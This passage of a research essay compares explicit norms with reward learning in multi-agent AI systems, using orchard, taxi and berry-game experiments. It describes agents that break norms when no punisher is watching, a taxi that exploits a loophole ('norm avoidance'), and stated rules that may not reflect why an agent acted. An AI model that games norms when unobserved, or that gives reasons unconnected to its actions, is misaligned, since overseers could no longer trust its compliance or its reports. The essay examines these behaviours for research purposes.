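None of these steps requires a rule stated in words, or even one represented inside any agent. A habit can serve as the signal. Sen and Airiau's simulated drivers, for example, all came to use the same side of the road although each learned only from its own payoffs. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell accept that a classification institution can be entirely implicit, so that an outsider can find out what the group punishes only by watching or asking. They think small hunter-gatherer bands worked this way for most of human evolution.

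They reply that implicit institutions come under strain as groups grow, because more kinds of people doing more kinds of things produce more cases on which members disagree. An identifiable source of norms can settle whether a player may skip a round after two contributions, and can do so before the disagreement leaves the group without a deterrent. It can also change a norm by announcing a new one. When a legislature starts requiring seatbelts, for example, most people wear them after a period of adjustment. Unspoken conventions usually change only when enough people switch together. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a minority had to reach about 25% of the group before everyone adopted its convention.

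The coordination argument is strongest for groups that are large, varied or changing. Even for these groups, it supports a shared source of answers, which agents could consult without storing any rules themselves.

### Telling a newcomer

An agent that stores a rule like "leave the last apple" separately from its policy can send it to a newcomer in one message. A trained policy mixes the group's norms with everything else the agent has learned, such as the layout of the orchard and the habits of its partners, so nobody can extract the rule and give it to another agent.

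Agents with explicit norms can also combine separate rules. If communities differ in which of ten possible rules they enforce, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and a learner that has to train separately for each would have to train 1,024 times. An agent that can plan around any set of rules, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents do, only needs to know which of the ten rules its new community enforces.

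Research on people gives some support to the idea that habits transfer badly. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, imagines children in Victorian society who learned from smiles and scoldings to stand whenever an adult entered the room. Standing became a reflex with repetition, and the children would have found it hard to stop if told to. Heyes also discusses research on economic games, in which people who had experienced institutions that effectively punished stinginess became more generous but no more likely to punish other players for being stingy. A belief that giving is right should have affected both, so Heyes thinks these people had learned a narrower lesson from reward and punishment.

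However, some agents carry skills to new partners without any stated rules. Weis and colleagues' sequence models adapt to an unfamiliar partner within a single episode. But each agent has to adapt from its own experience and cannot pass what it learns to agents that arrive later.

A more serious difficulty is that a message helps only if the recipient understands it as the sender did. "Leave one apple in every patch" is of little use to an agent that draws patch boundaries differently. Clear rules can also conflict. If the only path to a polluted river crosses someone else's territory, an agent that must clean the river and must not trespass needs to know which rule takes priority, and it can't determine this from either rule. Combining rules therefore requires an agreed ranking or someone to ask.

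Newcomers can also infer a rule that nobody tells them, and a separate component for inferring rules seems to help. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that language-model newcomers with only a memory of past interactions mostly failed to learn a group's norm, and did better when they had this kind of component.

### Inspecting and disputing a rule

Explicit norms make it easier to find out why an agent misbehaved. If an agent strips an orchard bare, it may have had the wrong rule, misjudged the situation or ignored a rule it had. With a reward-only learner, the people responsible have to guess which from its behaviour, but if an agent wrote its rule down, they can read it. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, for instance, one agent wrote a rule that required a symbol the group enforced, but also another symbol and two words that the group didn't enforce. Any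 member of the group could point out that mistake.

Stating a rule also lets people argue about it and teach it, which they cannot do with a habit that nobody has described. Heyes calls statements about what is appropriate, required or forbidden "commentary". People use commentary to negotiate what the norms should be, to dispute whether a particular act was a violation, and to teach their children.

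An agent's stated rule may have nothing to do with why it acted. People also give reasons that were not behind their actions. Leibo and colleagues (2026) mention patients with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres. When the hemisphere without speech starts an action, the speaking hemisphere sees it and immediately invents a plausible explanation, with full confidence. They also describe experiments in which people had to judge data that went against their politics. People who were better with numbers were sometimes worse at this, perhaps because they were better at explaining the data away. A language-model agent could likewise write fluent justifications that don't reflect why it acted.

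Researchers can test for this by changing the rule and checking whether the agent's behavior changes. Leibo and colleagues define a test of this type for conventions. It replaces a fraction *f* of an agent's memories of other people doing *a* in some situation with memories of people doing *b*. The agent is sensitive to the convention if *b* becomes more likely as *f* grows and *a* is less likely when *f* reaches 1 than it was at the start. For a stated rule, researchers could change "leave one apple" to "leave two". An agent that still leaves one apple was not using the rule. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's planners would pass because they are built to choose actions by consulting the rules they believe, but researchers would have to run the test to find out whether a language-model agent passes.

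### Knowing a norm without adopting it

When designers put a norm into the reward as a penalty, they change the agent's goals. If the agent then moves to an orchard where anyone may take the last apple, it has to unlearn its reluctance to take it. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula, the apple's value to the agent stays the same, and only p, the probability the agent assigns to the norm being in force, has to change. This would be useful for an agent that works for one person and deals with many groups, since it could respect each group's norms while still pursuing its user's goals.

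Hadfield argues in her talk that a person set down in any human community, at any time in history, could work out from others' behaviour what was acceptable there. She calls this ability normative competence, and wants AI developers to build it into their systems instead of giving them a list of norms.

However, an agent can use knowledge of a norm to get around it. Suppose a player in the public goods game understands perfectly well that free-riding is a violation, and also notices that one of the three potential punishers is asleep. Free-riding now brings 17 and contributing 16, so it free-rides. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell therefore distinguish normative competence from normative compliance, and define a measure for each:

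- An agent is competent if its expected reward, after subtracting sanctions, comes within a small amount ε of what it would earn if it already knew the group's norms.
- An agent is compliant if it has low "sanction regret", which is the number of extra punishable acts it commits compared with the group's established behaviour. An act counts even if nobody punishes it, and later acts count for less.

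The player that waits for a punisher to fall asleep scores well on competence and badly on compliance.

Separating knowledge of norms from the motive to follow them leaves designers to supply the motive. Human minds may supply it automatically. In Sripada and Stich's model of norm psychology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people are motivated to follow a norm for its own sake as soon as they store it. Other motives can still outweigh this one, as when someone feels motivated to follow the norm of leaving a 20% tip but decides to keep the money. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) proposes an artificial counterpart of guilt, in which an agent incurs a loss whenever it predicts that the community would judge its action wrongful, whether or not anyone is watching. This changes the agent's goals only by adding a general aversion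 to what the community considers wrong. Designers would not need to add a separate aversion for apples, rivers and every other subject of a norm.

### Rules run out

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare designing a reward for an AI system to writing a contract for a worker. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts leave things out. Drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, and they don't bother to cover some that they do. They omit terms that depend on facts a court could not verify. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Designers of rewards face most of the same limits, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

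One argument uses an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot is trained to carry boxes across a room, with a reward for each box. After training, someone puts a vase in its path. The robot walks into the vase because its reward doesn't take vases into account. A person paid by the box would walk around it, even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she knows that courts, employers and neighbours would hold her responsible for breaking it. Lawyers say that such a contract has implied terms, which come from the surrounding law and culture.

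The example may not favour explicit norms over rewards. A designer could add the rule "don't break vases", but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading a community's norms into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract. Each exception to the rule needs another rule, which will have exceptions of its own. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people need urgently, perhaps nobody cares about a broken vase. But if the vase is sacred, those same people might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and harm their recovery.

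Writing down only some norms can make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics about workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to rewards, but explicit norms could have the same effect. If a group punishes agents for failing to clean the river within 20 steps and has no other rules, the agents may keep the river clean but neglect the orchards.

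Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell reply that agents should make these judgements when they act, instead of relying on rules that developers load in advance. Before acting, an agent would

1. predict how the relevant classification institutions would class the action,
2. predict how likely punishment is, both formal and informal, and
3. adjust what it does.

They give the example of an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. Many people on social media say that one longstanding supplier has not paid its taxes. In another version, a lower court has found the supplier guilty. A rule against dealing with lawbreakers doesn't determine whether the agent should drop the supplier in either version. Laws are deliberately general, and nobody can be sure in advance how a court will apply them to a new case.

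Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose Model Specification Institutions to help agents make such predictions. Citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries would write general standards, publish worked examples and answer agents' questions while the agents are working. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who takes part. In her talk, Hadfield makes a related complaint about "constitutional AI", a method that trains a model on a written list of principles. She argues that a real constitution contains phrases as open as "due process" and works only because courts with settled procedures decide what they mean.

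This seems a good reply to the charge of incompleteness, but it changes what "explicit norms" should mean for an agent. The agent needs a component that predicts what a recognised source would decide, which is closer to a norm classifier than to a list of rules. The reply also depends on institutions that agents can consult quickly and with little effort, and on agents that recognise when they ought to ask. Some mistakes would remain because, as the essay acknowledges, an agent that can discover a norm only by breaking it cannot do as well as one that knew the norm from the start. The essay is a research agenda and contains no experiments showing that agents can predict these decisions or recognise when to ask.

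### Norms that nobody has put into words

A further objection is that people follow many norms that neither they nor any institution could state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone. Leibo and colleagues make such norms central to their theory of appropriateness and think these norms guide most human social behaviour.

In Leibo and colleagues' theory, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. A person implicitly answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? For example, a simulated person named Alice sees an apple and a banana. If her memory contains the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples", she will probably eat the banana. The sentence is an explicit norm, which affects her only when she retrieves it. If the banana were replaced with a plate,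 Alice would not need a sentence in memory to stop her from eating the plate, because her network has already learned what plates are for. Implicit norms are in the network in the same way. An explicit norm can become implicit after enough repetition.

When an explicit norm conflicts with an implicit one, Leibo and colleagues think that people usually follow the implicit one. People can talk themselves out of an explicit norm but not an implicit one. For example, someone who feels obliged to give money to a distant charity may reflect that richer people don't give, and then no longer feel obliged. Leibo and colleagues see a parallel in language models, where training a behaviour into the weights is much more robust than asking for it in a prompt. If they are right, giving an agent a written rule is a comparatively weak way to make it behave well.

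The robustness of implicit norms is a disadvantage when the norm is bad. Proponents of implicit norms acknowledge that these norms change through repetition and are no more likely to change in response to good arguments than bad ones. Explicit rules are easier to discard than implicit norms, but also easier to correct.

None of this shows that reward-only learners are adequate. Leibo and colleagues reject numerical reward as the basis of human norms, partly because modellers have to choose the numbers by hand and small changes can alter the result. They also think a sanction does more than reward or punish its target. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister will never hear of it and so isn't punished, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. A learner that adjusts only to its own reward would not learn this.

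Their alternative is an agent that has absorbed a culture before it acts. In the 2024 version of the theory, Leibo and colleagues discuss an old problem, in which a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Researchers once expected to have to build in such common sense piece by piece. A language model has already learned that someone probably wants the phone, so its user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. That instruction is explicit, but it works only because the model has learned many norms that nobody wrote down for it.

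Leibo and colleagues support the theory mainly by reinterpreting existing findings about people. They claim that it explains as much as rival theories with fewer assumptions. They conjecture, but do not show, that populations of such agents would maintain their norms and that newcomers would adopt them. In their theory, explicit memories are still useful when a rule has rare exceptions or depends heavily on context, such as when someone joins a community with unusual norms.

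### Do people follow rules or habits?

If people follow norms by consulting rules in their heads, that would be some reason to build artificial agents the same way. Sripada and Stich's model includes an innate "norm database" that stores the norms a person has picked up. Heyes rejects this account. She thinks young children comply with norms and enforce them through the same reward learning and habit they use for everything else, without internal rules. In her view, explicit rules come later, as children gradually learn from other people how to think about what others expect, an ability that isn't complete until adulthood.

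Part of Heyes's evidence is that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 13 heard that members of a group usually listen to a certain kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and explained this with phrases like "that's not allowed". A mechanism specialized for detecting norms should not produce this error so regularly. In other experiments, adults judged faces or pieces of music and then learned whether other people agreed. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. Heyes notes that a defender of innate norm psychology could object that this second set of experiments concerns shared preferences, which nobody in the group need regard as obligatory.

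Three-year-olds who have watched an adult handle an object in a particular way often protest if a puppet then handles it differently. They may be defending a rule, but on Heyes's reading they dislike the unfamiliar action and have learned that words like "No!" and "Stop!" change what others do. To test this, she suggests first rewarding children for doing the opposite of what the adult does. If children learn to protest through reward, they should then object when the puppet copies the adult. If they are following an explicit rule, the earlier rewards should make little difference. Nobody had run this experiment when Heyes wrote.

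In a reply to Heyes, the philosophers Westra and Andrews (2023) broadly accept her criticism and her model but think that an even wider range of processes is involved. Their earlier paper, *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, calls this position normative pluralism. On this view, it may be a mistake to look for a single mechanism behind all norm-following.

Heyes also finds that explicit rules and habits affect each other. In games where players decide how far to trust a partner, they learn less from reward once the experimenter has told them about the partner's moral character. Rules that take effort at first can also become automatic with practice, as driving does. On her account, learning from reward can produce a good deal of compliance and even enforcement by itself, while explicit rules let people teach norms, negotiate them and argue about violations. This fits the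 arguments from communication and accountability better than it fits the claim that agents need rules to cooperate at all. But people are only a rough guide to artificial agents. A child gets years of smiles and scoldings from adults who already share a set of norms, and a group of agents learning together from scratch gets no such feedback.

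## Can every norm be written as a reward?

If designers could turn any norm into a reward, there would be little left of the contrast between explicit norms and learning from reward. They could make an agent lose some reward each time it takes the last apple, and an ordinary learner would do the rest. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation, much as NormGym does for each sanction:

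R′ = R − λ × v

Here R is the ordinary reward, v is the number of violations at this step, and λ is the penalty for each violation. The designer's code detects violations whether or not another agent notices them.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Suppose the last apple is worth 8 to an agent. If the penalty for taking it is 5, the agent takes the apple and still gains 3. A cautious designer might raise the penalty to 1,000. But suppose the agent could also earn 8 by picking permitted apples, with a 1% risk of knocking down a last apple by accident. The expected penalty is 10, so the agent doesn't pick them, although most people would probably accept the risk.

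Any penalty between 8 and 800 would give the right result in both cases. But if breaking the same norm earns the agent 2,000 elsewhere in the game, no single penalty works for all three cases. Only a penalty above 2,000 prevents that violation, and a penalty that large makes the agent refuse the 1% risk again.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, advises against penalties for a related reason. If rewards have no upper limit, some violation may always bring more reward than the penalty removes. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would raise a negative reward to zero and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

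Designers can instead use a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent first minimises expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward can rank all policies this way, except in degenerate cases. For example, with a penalty of 1,000 per violation, an agent accepts a 0.5% risk of violation for a gain of 8, because the expected penalty is only 5. With a penalty of 10,000, it still accepts a 0.05% risk for the same gain, whereas under a lexicographic ordering it would accept neither risk.

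The proof is about whether a reward can rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. It is easier to find a reward that only has to rank the right policy first. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) gives an algorithm that calculates penalties large enough to enforce a strict order of priority among norms. In response to this kind of point, Skalse and Abate argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies it does find.

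Strict priority can also produce absurd behaviour. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, consider environments where an agent always runs some risk of breaking its most important norm. Under strict priority, the agent will ignore its task and every other norm to reduce that risk even slightly. They therefore let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a tiny loss on a major one. They tested this with neural networks in Pac-Man. The algorithm for calculating penalties doesn't work at that scale, so they searched for good penalties by trying many values.

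### Deadlines

A standard reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. This makes a norm like "pay the cleaner within 30 steps" hard to write as a reward. If the state records only where the agents and apples are, the reward function can't distinguish an agent that is five steps late in paying from one that never hired a cleaner.

Adding memory to the state solves this. When the cleaner finishes, a counter starts at 30 and falls by one at each step. Paying removes the counter, and an agent that lets it run out loses λ. The reward again depends only on the current state, so ordinary reinforcement learning works. The agent must also observe the counter to plan when to pay.

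The 2025 system of Neufeld and colleagues builds such memories automatically. The designer writes a logical formula describing how an agent would violate the norm, and a program converts it into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The learner observes the state of every automaton along with the state of the world. When an automaton reaches its final state, the agent has violated the norm and receives the penalty. The automaton then resets to detect the next violation. After a missed deadline, it returns to its initial state. For a continuing duty, such as staying out of an orchard until the harvest ends, it returns to its previous state, because the agent could violate the duty again at the next step.

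Rewarding compliance, unlike punishing violations, gives agents a reason to stall. An agent rewarded for every step without a violation can earn more by making the game last longer. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan therefore switched from rewards for compliance to penalties for violations in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024).

Adding memory can greatly increase the number of states. The payment counter has 31 possible values, including "nothing owed", so it multiplies the number of states by 31. Ten independent debts would multiply it by about 800 trillion. But many norms need much less memory. For "pay before nightfall", the agent only has to remember whether it still owes anything. Neural networks also help, because they don't have to store a separate value for every state.

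### Duties that follow a violation

Some duties apply only to agents that have broken another norm. For example, an agent must not enter a neighbour's orchard, but if it does, it must tell the neighbour. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. An agent whose only goal is to avoid all violations has trouble with such duties, because once it has entered the orchard, it can no longer achieve that goal, and the goal gives it no reason to tell the neighbour.

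Separate penalties solve this problem. Suppose an agent loses 10 points for entering and another 6 for keeping quiet, while telling the neighbour takes time worth 1 point. An agent that has entered by mistake can't recover the 10, but it still does better by telling the neighbour. In case studies, the 2024 system handled contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines.

But a fine and a fee are the same when written as penalties in a reward. Entering and then telling reduces the agent's reward by 11. If the neighbour's apples are worth 15, the agent will enter and tell every day, just as it would if the neighbour sold tickets for 11. The designer can raise the penalty until entering is no longer worthwhile, but nothing in the reward will mark the act as forbidden.

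### Norms about how choices fit together

Some norms are harder to express as rewards, even without deadlines. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer who accepts several policies and wants a reward that makes all of them optimal and every other policy worse. They prove that for some sets of acceptable policies, no reward that depends only on the current step can do this. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid may go in any direction but must always keep going the same way.

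A case with two choices shows why. An agent sells apples to Ana and then to Ben, and can charge each of them a high or a low price. The norm is to charge both the same. Let the agent's reward be a_H or a_L for charging Ana the high or low price, and b_H or b_L for Ben. The four policies earn:

| Price for Ana | Price for Ben | Total reward | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | a_H + b_H | Yes |
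| Low | Low | a_L + b_L | Yes |
| High | Low | a_H + b_L | No |
| Low | High | a_L + b_H | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a_H + a_L + b_H + b_L, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four numbers works. Giving later rewards less weight doesn't help, because it only rescales Ben's numbers. The proof doesn't require the two acceptable policies to earn the same amount.

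Abel and colleagues also tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no matching reward, using randomly chosen sets in very small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists.

A designer could instead pick one acceptable policy and reward the agent for following it, such as by charging everyone the low price. Skalse and Abate note that this always works for a single policy that depends only on the current state and doesn't randomise. For example, the designer can give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it does what that policy would do. But this replaces the norm with a stricter one, since the agent is no longer free to charge both neighbours the high price. The designer must also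 know in advance what a compliant agent would do in every state, which leaves the agent little to learn.

Memory also solves the pricing problem. If the state in which the agent meets Ben includes the price Ana paid, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward when the prices differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that the limits Abel and colleagues prove apply to rewards defined on the environment's original states.

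Another solution is to keep several totals instead of one. The first total gains 1 if the agent charges Ana the high price and loses 1 if it charges Ben the high price. The second does the reverse. An agent that charges both the same price has 0 on each total, while an agent that charges them different prices has −1 on one, so the designer can require that neither total fall below 0. This needs no memory, but it fails if agents randomise. An agent that tosses a coin for each neighbour averages 0 on both totals and still charges different prices half the time.

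Other norms concern what remains possible, such as "never leave the orchard in a condition from which it cannot recover". In a known orchard, a designer can list the conditions that rule out recovery and penalise the agent for causing them. The list will be different in an orchard where apples grow back differently. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses such a norm in every environment, unless the norm doesn't really depend on how the environment works. An agent that stored the norm itself and had a model of its new orchard could work out the list on its own.

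Almost every norm can be written as a reward, provided the designer knows the environment and can add memory to the state. But the counters, formulas and lists of forbidden conditions used to do this are themselves a representation of the norm, which the designer still has to write into the code around the learner.

### Checking the agent's actions

Designers can also leave the reward alone and filter what the agent does. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes a "normative supervisor" from earlier work that does this. At each step, the supervisor

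1. translates the norms and the facts of the current state into a logic that allows for exceptions,
2. uses a theorem prover to work out which actions the norms forbid,
3. removes those actions, so that the agent picks the best of the rest, and
4. if no action is left, scores them all by how much they violate and allows only the least bad.

The theorem prover is useful because norms interact. Neufeld gives the example of traffic rules that forbid proceeding at a red light but permit turning right if it is safe. Applying them requires definitions, such as that turning right counts as proceeding, and perhaps that passing within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. With a prover, designers can write these rules separately without working out every combination by hand. They can also change a rule without retraining the policy, since the filter acts only on the trained policy's choices.

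The main weakness of such a filter is that it checks only one step at a time. An agent may drive legally into a narrow lane where it can neither stop nor leave without breaking a rule. Alcaraz points out that the learned policy can't prevent this, because it predicts rewards, not future violations. Filters also control only what the agent does. Ghoroghi (2026) notes in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that a building's temperature can still cross a limit after a filter has blocked every command predicted to cause this, because the filter's model of the building may be wrong.

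Neufeld also used the theorem prover during training, to decide when to penalize the agent. The agent learned to play a version of Pac-Man under a norm of "benevolence", which in practice meant not eating ghosts, even though eating them scores points. It kept separate estimates of future points and future violations. Neufeld tried two ways of combining these estimates, and both led to the same best policy regardless of the size of the penalty. This is presumably because one method puts avoiding violations first and the other calculates how much weight violations need.

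### Separate accounts for reward and violations

Alcaraz's thesis develops this approach into a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which a group of simulated stakeholders argue about when a norm applies. For example, an autonomous taxi is subject to a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police argue that the exception doesn't hold if there is a parking space nearby. An argument counts if no other argument defeats it, or if whatever defeats it is itself defeated. So when there is a parking space nearby, the police's argument defeats the taxi company's, and the norm applies.

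If the agent breaks a norm that applies, it receives a violation signal of −1, separate from its reward. It learns to predict both, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi is about to pick up a customer near a parking space, in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
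| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. A single combined reward would lead to the same choice only if the penalty were above 40, and keeping separate accounts avoids having to find that number.

Alcaraz tested the system on small grids, where training took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. In the first test, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking any norm. In a second test, it earned the maximum, again without violations, by exploiting a loophole in an explicit norm. The speed limit had an exception for taxis that were running late, which could apply only in the evening, so the taxi learned to wait until evening and then drive fast. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance". It resembles the way reward-only learners exploit loopholes in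 rewards.

Reasoning through a set of 2,000 arguments took about 6 milliseconds. The main drawback is that experts have to write the arguments and define the facts that trigger them. The trained agent also can't follow a new norm without further training, because it relies on the violations it learned to predict. Alcaraz compared only versions of the same system, so the experiments don't show whether a well-chosen penalty would have worked just as well. The violation signal is also a number that the agent learns from, so it is in effect a second reward.

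### A regulator for a group of learners

These supervisors deal with one agent and with norms written in advance. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman study five learners that share a resource while a sixth learner, the regulator, sets the norm during play. Their approach is meant for open systems, where designers can't count on agents to act for the common good and don't want them to attack each other.

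The players take turns, and each can consume up to 1,500 units per turn. After every round, a stock of size S grows by

0.3 × S × (1 − S/50,000)

The stock grows fastest at 25,000 units, when it adds 3,750 per round. If five players each take as much as they can, they consume 7,500 per round, twice the most the stock can replace, and an empty stock never recovers.

At the start of each period, the regulator sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier that determines the fine for exceeding it. Players see both numbers before they decide how much to consume. Each player learns from its own consumption and fines, while the regulator learns from how much the whole group consumes. Because the limit is an input to the players' policy, they can learn to respond to many limits, and the regulator can change the norm without waiting for them to learn a new policy.

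Cheang and colleagues ran each version ten times. When the regulator acted every 50 steps, the group's total consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode. Keeping the stock at its most productive level for a full episode of 1,000 steps would yield 750,000. Consumption later dropped by about a third, and they suspect unstable training was the cause. Groups whose regulator acted only every 500 steps never reached the consumption levels of groups with more active regulators. A regulator that acts less often has fewer chances to learn, and the stock may collapse before it can react.

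Larger fines also helped. Groups with a fixed multiplier of 2 or 3 consumed more in total than groups with 0.5 or 1, probably because players learned to stay below the limit and so preserved the stock. Letting the regulator adjust the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit.

The players in this model know the norm, but they follow it only because fines reduce their reward. The experiments vary the size of the fines and how often the norm changes. Every group has a regulator and sees the current limit, so the experiments can't show how much announcing the limit contributes. To find out, researchers could charge another group the same fines without showing it the limit.

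## Does learning what the group punishes improve cooperation?

The players in Cheang, José and Sichman's experiments saw a limit set by a regulator. In Vinitsky and colleagues' Classifier Norm Model (first posted in 2021, published in a journal in 2023), nobody sets or announces a norm. Agents can zap each other freely, and each agent's norm classifier learns from the public record what behavior the group tends to punish. The agent then earns a bonus for punishing the same behavior.

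### Learning from the record of punishments

A first zap freezes its target for 25 steps. A second zap within 50 steps deducts 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. The record covers every moment when an agent has another agent in range and could fire, and whether it did.

Vinitsky and colleagues made sanctions public because most methods that reliably solve such dilemmas require agents to see each other's rewards. Competing car companies may refuse to share their cars' reward functions, and human drivers have none to share, but those nearby can observe a sanction such as a honk.

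The record contains only one image of what the potential zapper saw. That is enough because the games colour each agent according to what it did recently. The classifier therefore can't learn norms about behaviour that leaves no visible trace.

Each agent trains its own classifier on these records. Let c be the image, let z be 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't, and let D(c) be the probability of a zap that the classifier predicts from the image. With M records, training reduces the loss

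L = −(1/M) × Σ [z × log D(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − D(c))]

If the classifier predicts a 0.9 probability of firing and the agent fired, the record adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the agent did not fire, the record adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily.

Zaps are rare, so the training procedure samples up to 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps from each batch and gives the two groups equal weight. This makes the predictions higher than the actual zap rates. Suppose agents zap 3% of the targets in range, but 6% of those that have recently been free-riding. A classifier trained on the raw record would predict 0.06 for free riders, while one trained with equal weights would predict about 0.67. A prediction above 0.5 therefore means that agents zap this kind of target more often than average, though they may still do so rarely.

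The record also counts zaps as disapproval when they have another purpose, such as beating a rival to a berry. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the first "norm" the classifiers learn may be as simple as zapping whoever is competing for a visible berry.

### A motive to punish what others punish

The classifier affects behaviour in two ways. First, the agent's policy receives the prediction as an extra input, rounded to yes or no. Second, the agent's reward changes whenever it zaps someone:

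- If D(c) is at least 0.5, the agent gains a bonus α.
- If D(c) is below 0.5, the agent loses a penalty β.
- If the agent doesn't fire, nothing is added or subtracted.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, so an agent that zapped regardless of the classifier's prediction would lose reward unless the classifier predicted disapproval more than two thirds of the time. In the berry game, α was 0.2, β was 0.4, and a berry was worth 1 or 2. In the pollution game, α was 1, β was 2, and an apple was worth 1.

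Agents receive no bonus for complying with the norm. The classifier predicts from the scene in front of the agent whether the group would zap, but the design does not use it to check the agent's own next move. Agents learn to comply as any reward-only learner would, by finding out which behaviour gets them zapped. The explicit part of the model therefore mainly guides enforcement.

### Which berry to plant and which waste to clean

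The berry game, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 agents and 384 sites where berries grow in red, green or blue. Agents can replant a site in a different colour. Each site produces berries at a rate proportional to the number of berries of its own colour, so a field with only one colour grows about three times as many berries as an even mix of three. Half the agents get 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. If an even mix provides one berry per agent in some period, each agent's reward in that period is roughly as follows, ignoring the time spent planting:

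| Field | Berries per agent | Agents that prefer red | Agents that prefer green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even mix | 1 | At most 2 | At most 2 |
| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Everyone does better with any single colour than with the mix, but the two halves of the group disagree about which colour to plant. The start-up problem is that, at first, one agent replants a red site in green and another turns it back, so planting achieves nothing. The free-rider problem arises once most agents plant the same colour, because an agent then does best to stop planting and spend its time eating.

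An agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so other agents can recognise free riders and agents that plant the wrong colour. As one colour spreads across the field, eating becomes less likely to turn an agent grey, because there is less left to replant. Before Vinitsky and colleagues added this reduction, agents learned to keep recolouring berries just to avoid looking like free riders.

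The pollution game is a variant of Cleanup with two kinds of waste. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other, and don't grow at all if agents clean both equally. The agents have to agree on which kind to clean, and enough of them have to leave the apples to clean it. An agent's colour again shows its recent work, and turns grey if the agent eats more than 20 apples without cleaning.

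### More cooperation from similar punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues found that groups using the full model had a higher average collective return in both games than groups using the same learning algorithm without the classifier or the bonus. They ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. The return included the losses from zaps but not the bonuses for punishing, so the bonuses did not inflate it.

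The groups also coordinated better. In the berry game, the most common colour filled more than half the field on average, and in the pollution game the groups concentrated on one kind of waste. But individual runs varied widely, so the averages don't describe a typical group.

Groups with the model did better without zapping less. They zapped about as often as groups without it in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, but they chose different targets. Vinitsky and colleagues estimated how likely an agent of each colour was to be zapped, and found that the model increased the extra risk for agents that free-rode or planted the second most common colour. An agent could then learn from its own losses that planting the dominant colour was safer.

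Zaps increased only in the pollution game, so more punishment overall might explain at least part of the group returns there, but it can't explain those in the berry game. The difference may be due to the reward for a zap that matched the classifier's prediction, which was as much as an apple in the pollution game but only a fifth of the least valuable berry in the berry game.

The classifiers soon became accurate at predicting zaps, partly because the bonus made their predictions come true. If the classifiers predict that agents will zap grey agents, agents earn more by doing so, and the next records match the prediction. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. A chance pattern in early, nearly random behaviour can grow into a norm. This helps with the start-up problem because the group doesn't need a good reason to pick one colour over another.

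### Settling on blue

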